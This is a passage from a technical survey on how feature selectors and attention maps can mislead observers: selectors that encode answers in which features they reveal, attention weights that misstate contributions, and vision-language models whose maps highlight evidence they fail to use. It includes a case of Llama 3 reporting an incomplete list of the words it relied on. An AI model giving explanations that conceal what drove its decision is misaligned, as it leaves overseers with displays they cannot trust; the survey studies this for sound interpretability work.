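The lemma describes the best possible pair, which training may never reach. On the digits, INVASE revealed much the same pixels whatever the digit was, so its selection was a poor code for the digit. Still, its predictor reached 93.1% accuracy while EVAL-X reached only 50.3% on the same pixels, so a large part of the predictor's accuracy probably came from information encoded in the choice of pixels.

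Observers can sometimes spot such a code. Jethani and colleagues also ran the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75% accuracy, but EVAL-X reached only 54% from the regions L2X revealed. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether their displays contained enough information for the diagnosis, and L2X came last.

### Codes made of words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already described the problem in text classifiers that display a few words, called a *rationale*, as the grounds for their answer. In its simplest example, the selector displays the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then classify every review correctly, whatever the words are. A selector could also display a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

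The paper reports a possible real case in reviews of how beers look. An existing method that had to keep its rationales short tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews mention a colour near the beginning, so the selector could have used some colours as a code for good reviews and others for bad ones. The method's accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text, which suggests that it had learned a code that did not work as well on them. But the evidence is weak, because colour is also a real part of how a beer looks.

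In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers built a selector that predicts the answer from the whole review and then chooses about eight words to display. They trained one predictor on the displayed words and another on the remaining words. A model that read the whole review reached 87.1%.

| How the displayed words were chosen | Accuracy from displayed words | Accuracy from leftover words |
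|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| By a selector that predicts first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| By the same selector, with a penalty for informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector in the second row left more useful information in the undisplayed words than a random choice did, yet its predictor did almost as well as the model that read everything. Much of the displayed words' apparent value must therefore have come from the fact that the selector chose them. In the last row, a third network is trained to predict the answer from the undisplayed words, and the selector loses points when that network succeeds. This corrects the problem by pushing the informative words into the display, though it slightly lowers accuracy.

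### Leaving out the feature that decides what matters

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 2 describes an omission that is harder to notice, because everything on display can be relevant. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a protein in the blood that indicates heart damage. If the troponin level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best predictor of the patient's outcome. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray could be more useful. The selector can check the troponin level and then display only the heart scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can tell from the choice of image whether the troponin level was normal. A doctor would see a sensible image and have no hint that the blood test affected the prediction.

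The lemma covers any process that works like a decision tree, in which some features determine the branch and each branch uses a distinct set of features to produce the answer. If revealing features is penalized, the best selector leaves out any feature that serves only to pick the branch. Jethani and colleagues prove this by comparing a selector that reveals every feature on the path through the tree with one that reveals only the set at the end of the branch. Because each branch has a different set, the predictor can identify the branch from the set alone, so both selectors allow equally good predictions. The second reveals fewer features, so its penalty is smaller.

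An example from Puli and colleagues uses three fair coins, a, b and c, to show how much information the choice can add. If c is heads, the answer matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. Someone who sees only that a is heads can be 70% sure that the answer is heads, because the answer is equally likely to depend on a or b. If a selector instead looks at c and reveals whichever of the other two coins matters, someone who knows this rule and sees that a is heads can be 90% sure. The extra 20 percentage points come from what the choice reveals about c, even though the selector never shows c itself.

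Penalising informative leftovers would not expose this selector. When c is heads, the selector reveals a and leaves b and c. Without a, these give no information about the answer, so a third network trained on them would do no better than chance.

Puli and colleagues found the same omission in Llama 3, a large language model, with no separate predictor involved. They gave it short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge whether the review of the film was positive and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. The listed adjective changed when the closing sentence did, so that sentence had affected the selection.

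### Features that work like a switch

Lemma 1 needs at least as many features as classes, and Lemma 2 needs a different set of features for each branch. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) showed that the problem arises without either condition. It considers *switch features*, which affect the answer only through the range their value falls in.

Suppose a café's profit depends on its coffee sales, but each cup earns more on days below 20°C. The temperature is a switch feature, since 5°C and 15°C have the same effect. Both branches use coffee sales, so revealing sales does not identify the branch, and Lemma 2 does not apply. But L2X and INVASE replace hidden features with a fixed value, usually zero. The selector can therefore reveal the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, and the predictor can learn that the fixed value means "warm". Its predictions are as good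 as when the temperature is always revealed, and the selector avoids the penalty for one feature on every warm day.

The general proof works the same way. It starts with a selector that always reveals the switch feature. The selector is then changed to hide the feature whenever its value falls in one particular range, and the predictor treats a blank as meaning that range. The predictions do not change, because the exact value within a range has no effect, but the penalty falls. The selector can do this for the most common range, so it can hide the feature at least as often as that range occurs.

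Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 features, in which the sign of the last one, the switch feature, determined which formula produced the answer. Positive and negative values were equally common, so by this argument, a selector can hide the switch feature half the time. INVASE revealed it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important features, and counting the switch feature as found raised this above 99%, so nearly all the important features INVASE missed were the switch feature. Between 1% and 9% of the features INVASE revealed were irrelevant.

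The match with one half could be partly luck. In these data the two formulas also use different features, so by Lemma 2 the best selector would never reveal the switch. Jethani and colleagues had run both methods on similar data and found that they revealed the switch in 24% to 62% of cases.

Ellinson and colleagues' own method replaces hidden values with random draws from the same feature. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature, so the predictor can no longer detect that it was hidden. If the selector still hid the temperature on warm days, the predictor would receive a cold reading on many of them and make mistakes. In a typical run, this method and REAL-X both revealed the switch feature in every case. Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to prevent codes by training the predictor on random selections.

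A code can remain even when the predictor is no longer able to read it. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to a single region of an image in which the colour of one half determined whether the upper or the lower animal picture gave the answer. REAL-X displayed the relevant animal every time and never the colour. The three-coin example shows why. Revealing c alone does not help a predictor, while revealing whichever of a and b matters lets it guess correctly 90% of the time, even if it knows no code and is only 70% confident. A selector that can reveal only one feature therefore does best by using c to choose between a and b, without revealing c.

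Neither remedy would work for AttentionAgent. Its controller receives the coordinates of the chosen patches directly, so hiding the selector's choice would leave the controller with nothing to act on.

### When the observer knows the rule

Encoding misleads people who judge a display only by its content. People who also know how the selector chooses can often work out what the choice conveys, in which case the encoding may do no harm.

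AttentionAgent comes close to this. Its selector has only 1,184 parameters and computes each patch's key and query from that patch's own pixels, so anyone can feed it patches and see which ones receive votes. If fire always outranks everything else, then fire at a location already implies that the agent selected that location, and learning of the selection adds no information. By Puli and colleagues' definition, this part of the selection is not encoding. The selection still carries information about the rest of the screen, because a piece of wall in the top ten means that there was no more fire to select. An observer who knows the ranking can draw the same conclusion from the map. Similarly, a viewer who knows that the agent trained on noise selects only noise can find the road in the gaps between the selected patches.

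Knowing the rule helps much less with L2X than with AttentionAgent, where decoding the selection leads back to evidence in the picture. An observer of L2X could learn which pixels go with which digit and soon predict the answer from the pixel, but they still wouldn't know which pen strokes led the selector to that digit. To find out, they would have to understand the selector, a network with nearly 400,000 weights, and the display was meant to spare them that kind of work.

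In the troponin case, the doctor can interpret the choice of image only if they know the rule behind it. If the hospital has a written rule that patients with abnormal troponin get a heart scan, a doctor who sees the scan on display knows the troponin was abnormal. If a network learned the rule and nobody has described it, the doctor has no way to know. Displaying the troponin level next to the image solves the problem, because the display then contains everything informative that the selection depended on. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A display that always shows the same features also has no code, since there is no choice to interpret, but it may leave out what matters for a particular patient.

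A rule that observers infer from ordinary frames may also fail in unusual ones, because the votes for each patch depend on the rest of the picture. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass in CarRacing with online videos, AttentionAgent's selected patches moved from the road to a cat with a white belly. At least in that case, anyone watching the map could see that the coordinates no longer stood for the edge of the road.

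## Residual connections and blended tokens in transformers

AttentionAgent's controller receives only positions, but attention in a transformer also moves content between tokens. Each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds content from other tokens to it. The attention map does not show how much content each weight brings in or which token that content originally came from.

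Each layer has an attention stage, usually with several heads, and then a feed-forward stage that processes each token separately. Residual connections carry a token's existing content around both stages.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

How much a token contributes depends on its attention weight and on the length, or *norm*, of its value vector. Suppose a network is updating one token. It gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1, but A's value vector is short and B's is long:

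| Source | Weight | Norm | Weight × norm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Token B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Residual connection | none | 3 | 3.00 | 84% |

On the attention map, A is bright and B is nearly dark, although B contributes more than five times as much as A to the result. The residual connection contributes most of the result but does not appear on the map.

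Norms also have a weakness, because they ignore direction. If B's contribution points the opposite way from the residual vector, it shrinks the result from 3 to about 2.5. Two long contributions in opposite directions cancel, yet each would get a large share in the table. And if a later stage responds only to the direction of A's vector, A's 2.5% could decide the outcome.

### How much of a token comes from other tokens

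Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, made this correction for 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in missing words. They split each token's new vector exactly into a part from the token itself, including what the residual connection carries, and a part from all other tokens. The *mixing ratio* compares the two:

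r = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

If A and B in the example are both other tokens, the attention weights alone give a ratio of 100%. Including norms and the residual connection, the ratio ranges from 12%, if the contributions of A and B point in opposite directions, to 16%, if they point in the same direction.

These are the average ratios for the base versions of the two models:

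| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, assuming the residual counts for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, norms and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Normalisation rescales each vector after the addition. Including the residual connection causes the largest drop. The values behind the averages vary widely, though, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base.

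Earlier researchers had used the assumption in the third row to trace information across layers. *GlobEnc* (2022) found that such tracing worked much better with measured ratios. Even the fixed half worked better than leaving out the residual connection.

BERT's training in particular encourages it to preserve its tokens, because most of the words it receives are correct and it is rewarded for reproducing them. Current chat models are *decoders*. They predict the next token, and each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so their ratios could be quite different. The exact split is still possible for decoders, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives one for Llama and Qwen.

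Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, took a simpler measurement in LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer decoder. They divided the norm of the attention stage's output by the norm of the vector on the residual connection. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22 and 0.08 in the last layer. Attention therefore supplied about 58% of the sum of the two norms in the first layer, 23% in layers 5 to 16 and 7% in the last layer. Some of attention's share came from the token's attention to itself.

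Saikumar and Varghese then switched off between 8 and 16 of the 40 attention stages in two versions of the model. Average accuracy on seven language tests stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. An observer can draw an attention map for each of those stages, although switching them off barely changed the model's accuracy.

The newer and larger Llama 3.1 70B shows a similar decline. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that attention's contribution relative to the residual was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. One reason for the decline is that every layer adds to the residual vector, so later additions are smaller in comparison.

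Csordás and colleagues also measured direction, and found that much of the first half of the network tended to erase what the residual vector contained, while the second half tended to strengthen it. This weakens Saikumar and Varghese's inference from the vector's nearly constant direction that late attention stages add almost nothing, because a large addition along the same direction would also leave the direction unchanged. Their norm measurements are better evidence for that claim.

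A small addition can still be important. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of a model harmed prediction of the current token about as much as skipping layers in the first half. However, skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward stage, which may account for most of the effect. This would explain why Saikumar and Varghese could remove so many attention stages with so little loss in performance.

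### Why designers keep the bypass

Removing the residual connection would stop information from bypassing the attention stage, but it could also erase the differences between tokens. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens in a network made only of attention stages. Attention replaces each token with an average over the same set of tokens, which makes the tokens more alike. Their attention weights then become more alike too, which speeds up the process.

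Let res(X) be what remains of the tokens' vectors after subtracting the single vector that best fits all of them. For a network with L layers and one head in each,

‖res(output)‖ ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖res(input)‖^(3ᴸ)

where c depends on the network's learned weights. If c is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, they are at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Dong and colleagues call this *rank collapse*, because a table whose rows are all multiples of one row has a rank of one. They removed the residual connections from BERT and two other trained transformers, and the tokens quickly became nearly identical in all three. The test was harsh on the feed-forward stages, which can slow the collapse but had never received such input in training.

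Residual connections prevent the collapse by letting information skip layers. A network with L attention layers and H heads per layer has C(L, l) · Hˡ paths that pass through exactly l layers. With six layers and two heads per layer, one path skips every layer, 12 pass through exactly one and 64 pass through all six.

Dong and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks and tested paths of each length separately. In a six-layer network that had memorised random labels for sentences, the paths through one attention stage got more than 80% of the labels right on their own. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the path that skipped every stage carried no useful information. This helps people who read attention maps, because on a path with one attention stage, a single weight links the source to the output. However, the networks were tiny and the tasks were artificial.

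Some newer designs change the residual connection without removing it. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a scheme in which each stage receives a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that add up to 1. An observer could draw a second map showing these weights over layers instead of tokens, but information could still bypass any particular attention stage.

### Blending over layers

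Measuring contributions correctly in one layer doesn't show what the contributing vectors contain, because every token is a mixture after the first layer. The blending formula from the Atari agent, βⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢⱼ, also applies here, but the shares wᵢⱼ come from all the earlier attention stages.

Suppose each layer of BERT-base replaced the average 18.8% of every token's content with content from other tokens, and none of the original content ever returned. A token arriving at layer 10 would retain 0.812⁹, or about 15%, of its original content. Norms do not multiply this neatly, and Kobayashi and colleagues cite research showing that the original word could still be predicted well from a token's vector inside BERT, especially in the early layers. Still, if an attention map of layer 10 highlights the word "bank", the network may be using information that "bank" picked up from "river" several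 layers earlier.

Some recent large models use hard top-k attention, which gives a weight of exactly zero to all but the k highest-scoring tokens for each token. This removes the tiny weights in the dark parts of an attention map, but tokens still blend across layers. If each token drew on itself and only two others per layer, it could contain information from 3⁹ = 19,683 tokens by the time it reached layer 10.

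Real selections are larger. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) tests a related method, which computes attention from a small part of the text. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the first layer of a Llama model used a median of 2.9% of the tokens, about ten times as much as the other layers. A typical later layer therefore used roughly 370 tokens. If each of those had drawn on a different 370 tokens one layer earlier, two layers would cover the whole text. Selections overlap a great deal, so information spreads more slowly than this, but a small set of selected tokens can still carry information from many others.

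Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic question, replaced one token's vector at a chosen layer with an uninformative average, and measured how much the prediction changed. Replacing any token of the question affected the prediction until about the middle of the network. After that, replacing one had little effect, presumably because the model had already copied the information it needed to other tokens. An attention map from a late layer could therefore show little attention to a number that the answer depends on.

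*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information reaches a model's output indirectly, through other tokens. It studies programs that insert text, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt and need to know which insertions affected the output. In Qwen3-8B, a median of 71% of the effect of removing an insertion came through the direct route, in which the output draws on the inserted text within a single layer. The rest must have taken indirect routes.

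Some current models also replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, which pass a running summary of the text from token to token. Xu and colleagues proved that a token can affect such a layer either by adding its own content to the summary or by making everything already in the summary fade faster. Either effect can change the output without appearing on an attention map.

### Attention sinks

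Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) investigated what sinks contain in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They gave Llama, Qwen and Mistral models Wikipedia passages on four topics and trained a simple classifier to predict the topic from the vector at each position.

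In Qwen-2.5-3B, the strongest sink received 99% of the attention in one head, but the classifier named the topic correctly from that position only 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral, the classifier did best, at 42% correct, on a position that received on average no more than 0.4% of any head's attention. The positions that received the most attention were therefore among the least informative about the topic.

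Sinks contain one piece of information, the identity of the first token. The first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on nothing else. Llama and Mistral put the same start marker before every text, and Ruscio and colleagues found that the marker's vector was identical across eight different texts in every layer they measured. The sink in these models therefore reveals nothing about the text. Qwen has no start marker, so its sink varies with the first token. In one Qwen head, the first token predicted 91% of the variation in the main component of the head's output.

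The weight on a sink can matter even if the sink's content never changes. A head's weights add up to 1, so if the sink's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the combined weight of all the other tokens rises fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.50. Leaving the sink out of an attention map and rescaling the other weights makes the map easier to read but erases this difference.

Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance. LLaMA-3.2-1B appeared to give tokens 100 places back more than three times as much attention as tokens five places back. This was because their sampling at 100 places included the first token, so they excluded that distance from their analysis.

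### Position leaking into the weights

Ruscio and colleagues were mainly interested in how these models detect a token's position in the text. The models use rotary position encoding, which makes the score between two tokens depend on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions. The same two tokens, the same distance apart, should therefore get the same score at the start of a text as in the middle. Yet the attention weights show traces of absolute position.

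Most of the leak comes from softmax. Let f(i − j) be the score between the token at position i and an earlier one at position j, counting from zero. The weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ_{d=0}^{i} exp(f(d))

The numerator of each attention weight depends only on the distance, but the denominator has one term for every token so far. If all scores are equal, the second token of a text gives its predecessor a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth gives its predecessor 1/100. A later layer could use this dilution to compute a token's position in the text.

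To test this, Ruscio and colleagues let every token draw on the whole text, so that the denominator had the same number of terms everywhere. The trace of absolute position fell to 35% of its normal strength in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the remainder to positional information on the residual connection. Giving the start marker a random token's starting vector cut this remainder by 40% for the first five tokens in Llama, so part of it comes from the marker. The models were trained with tokens unable to draw on later ones, so removing that restriction may have changed other things too, and Ruscio and colleagues treat the split between the denominator and the residual connection as approximate.

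The leak is concentrated in the first 25 tokens or so, and the researchers did not connect it to any change in what the models write. If a decision did depend on the leak, an observer could not see this on the map, because position is not part of the content of any highlighted token.

### Weights that do part of the calculation

In soft attention, as in the hard selections of AttentionAgent and L2X, the choice of weights can itself carry information. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a clear case in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles using identities such as

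cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets how fast the angle turns as the number grows. The right-hand side multiplies a term for a by a term for b. An average with fixed weights can only add such terms. In this network, however, the weights rise and fall in regular waves as a and b change. When a weight that depends on a multiplies a value that comes from b, the result contains the products that the formula needs.

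The sum depends equally on a and b, but a viewer who saw a weight of 0.7 on a and 0.3 on b would probably conclude that a mattered more. The 0.7 is an intermediate result. Nanda and colleagues could establish this because the network was small enough to reverse-engineer completely.

### Patterns spread over several heads

People who inspect large models often look for a head with a recognisable job, such as finding the previous occurrence of a word. This assumes that each job belongs to one head. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports evidence against that assumption. They present the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

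Jermyn and colleagues trained a second network to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer using 100,000 *features*, each of which moves one kind of information between tokens. A feature could use any combination of the layer's attention maps. In a comparison version, each feature could use only a single head's map. That version usually needed two to four times as many active features at once to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers call this spreading of features over heads *attention superposition*.

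Features also seem to span multiple layers. The researchers needed about half as many active features to describe layers 4 and 10 together as to describe each layer separately.

Some features gave positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the one before it. A single head's attention map cannot show this pattern, because softmax never produces negative weights. The pattern appears only in the difference between two maps. Someone who inspects heads one at a time can therefore miss a pattern even when all the relevant weights are visible.

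Jermyn and colleagues thought the biggest open question was why a model attends where it does. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it may attend to the option it is about to name. The attention map would then show which option the model chose but not the reasoning behind the choice, so the order condition would fail.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions before most of these measurements existed. Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) mainly tested networks with a BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention stage then takes a weighted average of these vectors. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should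 lead to different predictions.

For the first test, they ranked the words of each text twice, once by attention weight and once by how much a small change in each word affected the prediction. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order. Across all their tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

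They also tried a simpler network that processes each word on its own before averaging. There, τ was about 0.65 on film reviews and between 0.48 and 0.84 across the tasks. Blending could explain the difference. In a BiLSTM, each word's vector already includes material from its neighbours, so a weight on the vector applies to that material too, whereas in the simpler network it applies only to the word itself.

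For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained networks. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but very different weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so neither set of weights explains it.

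In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's first result but rejected the argument from the second, which relied on substituting attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each text, and those weights did not come from any trained network. The network reduces a film review of about 179 words to one number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that an attention map can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

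They also tested whether the networks needed attention by setting all the weights equal and comparing F1 scores with those from learned weights. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. When sorting news articles by topic, the network scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Shuffling the weights could hardly have changed its predictions, so this task can't be used to determine whether attention explains anything. When identifying diabetes from hospital notes, the network scored 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones.

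Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks' attention maps were similar on short film-review sentences. On notes from patients without diabetes, the maps already varied a lot between networks, so finding another map was less surprising.

Their last check on ordinary maps gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

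| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked best in all four tasks, so they are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights reflect how important each word is. However, the BiLSTM had processed the whole text before setting them, so the scores cannot rule out that it encoded the answer in its choice of which words to weight heavily, as the selectors in the beer-review experiments may have done.

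The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. A set of attention weights can be useful even if other weights would produce the same prediction. Neither paper tested whether an attention map shows everything that influences a prediction, because both looked for alternative maps rather than influences outside the map. Later research gave another reason for caution by showing that training can make a network's attention maps look unrelated to what the network uses.

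*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the dispute mostly concerned simple text classifiers with one attention mechanism. Transformers have many attention heads, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152. Dangal and Shakya recently extended the question to decoders. They increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, because an earlier hypothesis held that these tokens help a model use context. Attention on the tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B predicted text no better, LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to do slightly worse, and the effect on OPT-1.3B averaged about zero.

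Inserting commas between clauses, by contrast, did improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya concluded that such words help through what their vectors contain, and that how much attention they receive matters little. The evidence is limited. The 16% increase in OPT-1.3B was from 1.13% to 1.31% of a token's attention, and they confirmed the increase only for words five places back, although they looked for benefits at 40 to 90 places. They also ran the two LLaMA models with only two random seeds each.

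Xu and colleagues put the question on firmer ground with computer-checked proofs. For a single head, they bounded how strongly the output at token t reacts to a small change in an earlier token s:

‖∂oₜ/∂hₛ‖ ≤ αₜₛ · cₜₛ

Here oₜ is the head's output at t, hₛ is the vector at s, and cₜₛ depends on the head's learned weights and on the other vectors. If the attention weight αₜₛ is zero, a small change in hₛ has no effect through that head. Applying this layer by layer shows that, to first order, inserted text can influence a standard transformer's output only if a chain of nonzero attention weights connects the text to the output.

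The proofs also show that a token's attention weight does not establish its influence on the output. A token with a weight of 0.99 can have no influence, because the head may turn its value into zeros or another head may cancel it. A token with almost no weight can also determine the output. In one constructed example, a token gets a weight of about two billionths, but different content in the same position would have attracted nearly all the attention and reversed the answer. That position acts as a trip wire like those in Space Invaders, but the attention map shows almost no weight there.

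Such extreme cases seem to be rare. Among 11,746 insertions that did affect Qwen3-8B's output, each received at least 1% of the attention from at least 11 heads. The more common problem was text that received plenty of attention but had no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention across all the heads show that the model used the text. On software projects it had not seen in training, the classifier was more accurate than seven other methods in each of the three standard transformers they tested. When they set it to miss about 1% of the insertions that affected the output, it ruled out between 44% and 66% of those that did not, depending on the model.

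Correcting the attention weights for the norms of the value vectors did not make this classifier more accurate on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the classifier had already learned which heads to discount. It uses 3,456 numbers for each piece of inserted text, three from every head, so an observer gets a classification of whether the model used the text but no single attention map to look at.

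## Vision-language models that look at the right place and answer wrongly

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and they often answer wrongly even when their attention maps are bright in the right place. If a model is asked how many legs a dog has and its map is bright over the legs, a viewer will assume that the model counted them, which is a claim about how the model used that part of the picture.

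### From picture to attention map

In most of these models, an image encoder, usually a transformer, cuts the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network then converts these vectors into tokens for a language model, which processes them together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in several of these studies, turns a picture into 576 image tokens.

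Researchers draw the map by taking the attention weights on the image tokens at the position just before the model's answer and arranging them over the picture. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each token it generates has 1,024 possible maps. Researchers usually average over the heads in a layer, then pick one layer or average over several.

How well a model's attention seems to pick out the evidence depends heavily on which layers are examined. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. People had drawn boxes around the part of each picture that contains the answer, and a patch counted as evidence if it overlapped a box. The researchers scored each attention map by its AUROC, the chance that a random evidence patch gets more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, so guessing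 scores 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, maps from the first half of the layers scored 59%, which on its own would suggest that the model had barely found the evidence. Maps from the second half scored 80%, and maps from the best tenth of the layers, which the researchers picked using a small set of labelled examples, scored 85%.

### Bright evidence and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues then compared right answers with wrong ones. In several model families, the deeper layers gave more attention to the image patches containing the evidence than to other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong. In their examples, a model refused to answer, named something that was not in the picture or got only part of the answer right, even though its attention map was bright over the correct region each time.

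To find out whether the models could do better with the same evidence, they dimmed each picture according to an attention map. They multiplied the brightness of every pixel by

0.5 + 0.5e

where e is the smoothed attention at that point, so areas with almost no attention lost about half their brightness. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, with gains between 3.6 and 11.1. Simply telling the models to attend to the evidence changed the share by less than one point in either direction.

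The largest gain, in a version of LLaVA, is weak evidence about that model's own attention. For technical reasons, Liu and colleagues took the maps for four of the eight models from Qwen2.5-VL, so LLaVA was answering from an image marked up with another model's map. The four models that used their own maps gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. In those cases, the model's attention contained information about the answer's location that the model had not fully used.

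Calling this "seeing" is still generous, because a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and misread a digit, much as 12 radiologists looked straight at a gorilla without reporting it. Dimming the rest of the picture may also help by removing distractions before the language model receives anything. The comparison also averages over many wrong answers, and the attention maps for some of them probably missed the evidence.

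A model can also identify an object correctly but lack the fact it needs to answer. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to separate this failure from a failure to recognise the object. One model said a moth was native to the East Coast of North America, although the species comes from Asia and Europe. It correctly said yes when asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth. The researchers counted an object as recognised only if the model also rejected three false names. If the original answer was wrong, they asked again with the object's name in the question, to test whether the model could supply the fact without having to identify the object from the picture. An attention map would probably be bright over the moth in either case.

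### Remembered answers

Sometimes a model answers with a remembered fact that is wrong for the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They tested five leading models of the time, mostly on counting. All five were right every time on unaltered pictures. On altered ones, they were right 17% of the time on average and gave the remembered answer 76% of the time. The test also included optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, and without these the average accuracy was 11%. For animals with an extra leg, it was 2%, whereas people who saw such an animal for two seconds were right 94% of the time. GPT-5, released later, scored 31% on the whole set.

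Vo and colleagues drew attention maps for one open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. For an image of a car with five Audi rings, the final layer's map was bright over all five, but the model answered "4". They present this and similar maps as illustrations and don't measure how often this mismatch occurs. It is also unclear whether the maps show attention from before or after the model chose its answer. They describe the maps as the attention of the answer token, which a model processes only after choosing it. The attention weights that help to choose that token belong to the previous position. If they used the token's own weights, the map shows where the model attended after it had answered.

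Their other test is better evidence that the model had the information and didn't use it. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the internal vectors of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier was right 95% of the time using vectors from the image encoder and 89% using those from the last layer of the language model. The full model was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. Information about the extra leg therefore seems to have reached the end of the network without changing the answer.

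Two details weaken this a little. An image editor had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the extra leg. The model was also right only 66% of the time at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task for which it had no remembered answer, so some of its errors probably come from poor counting.

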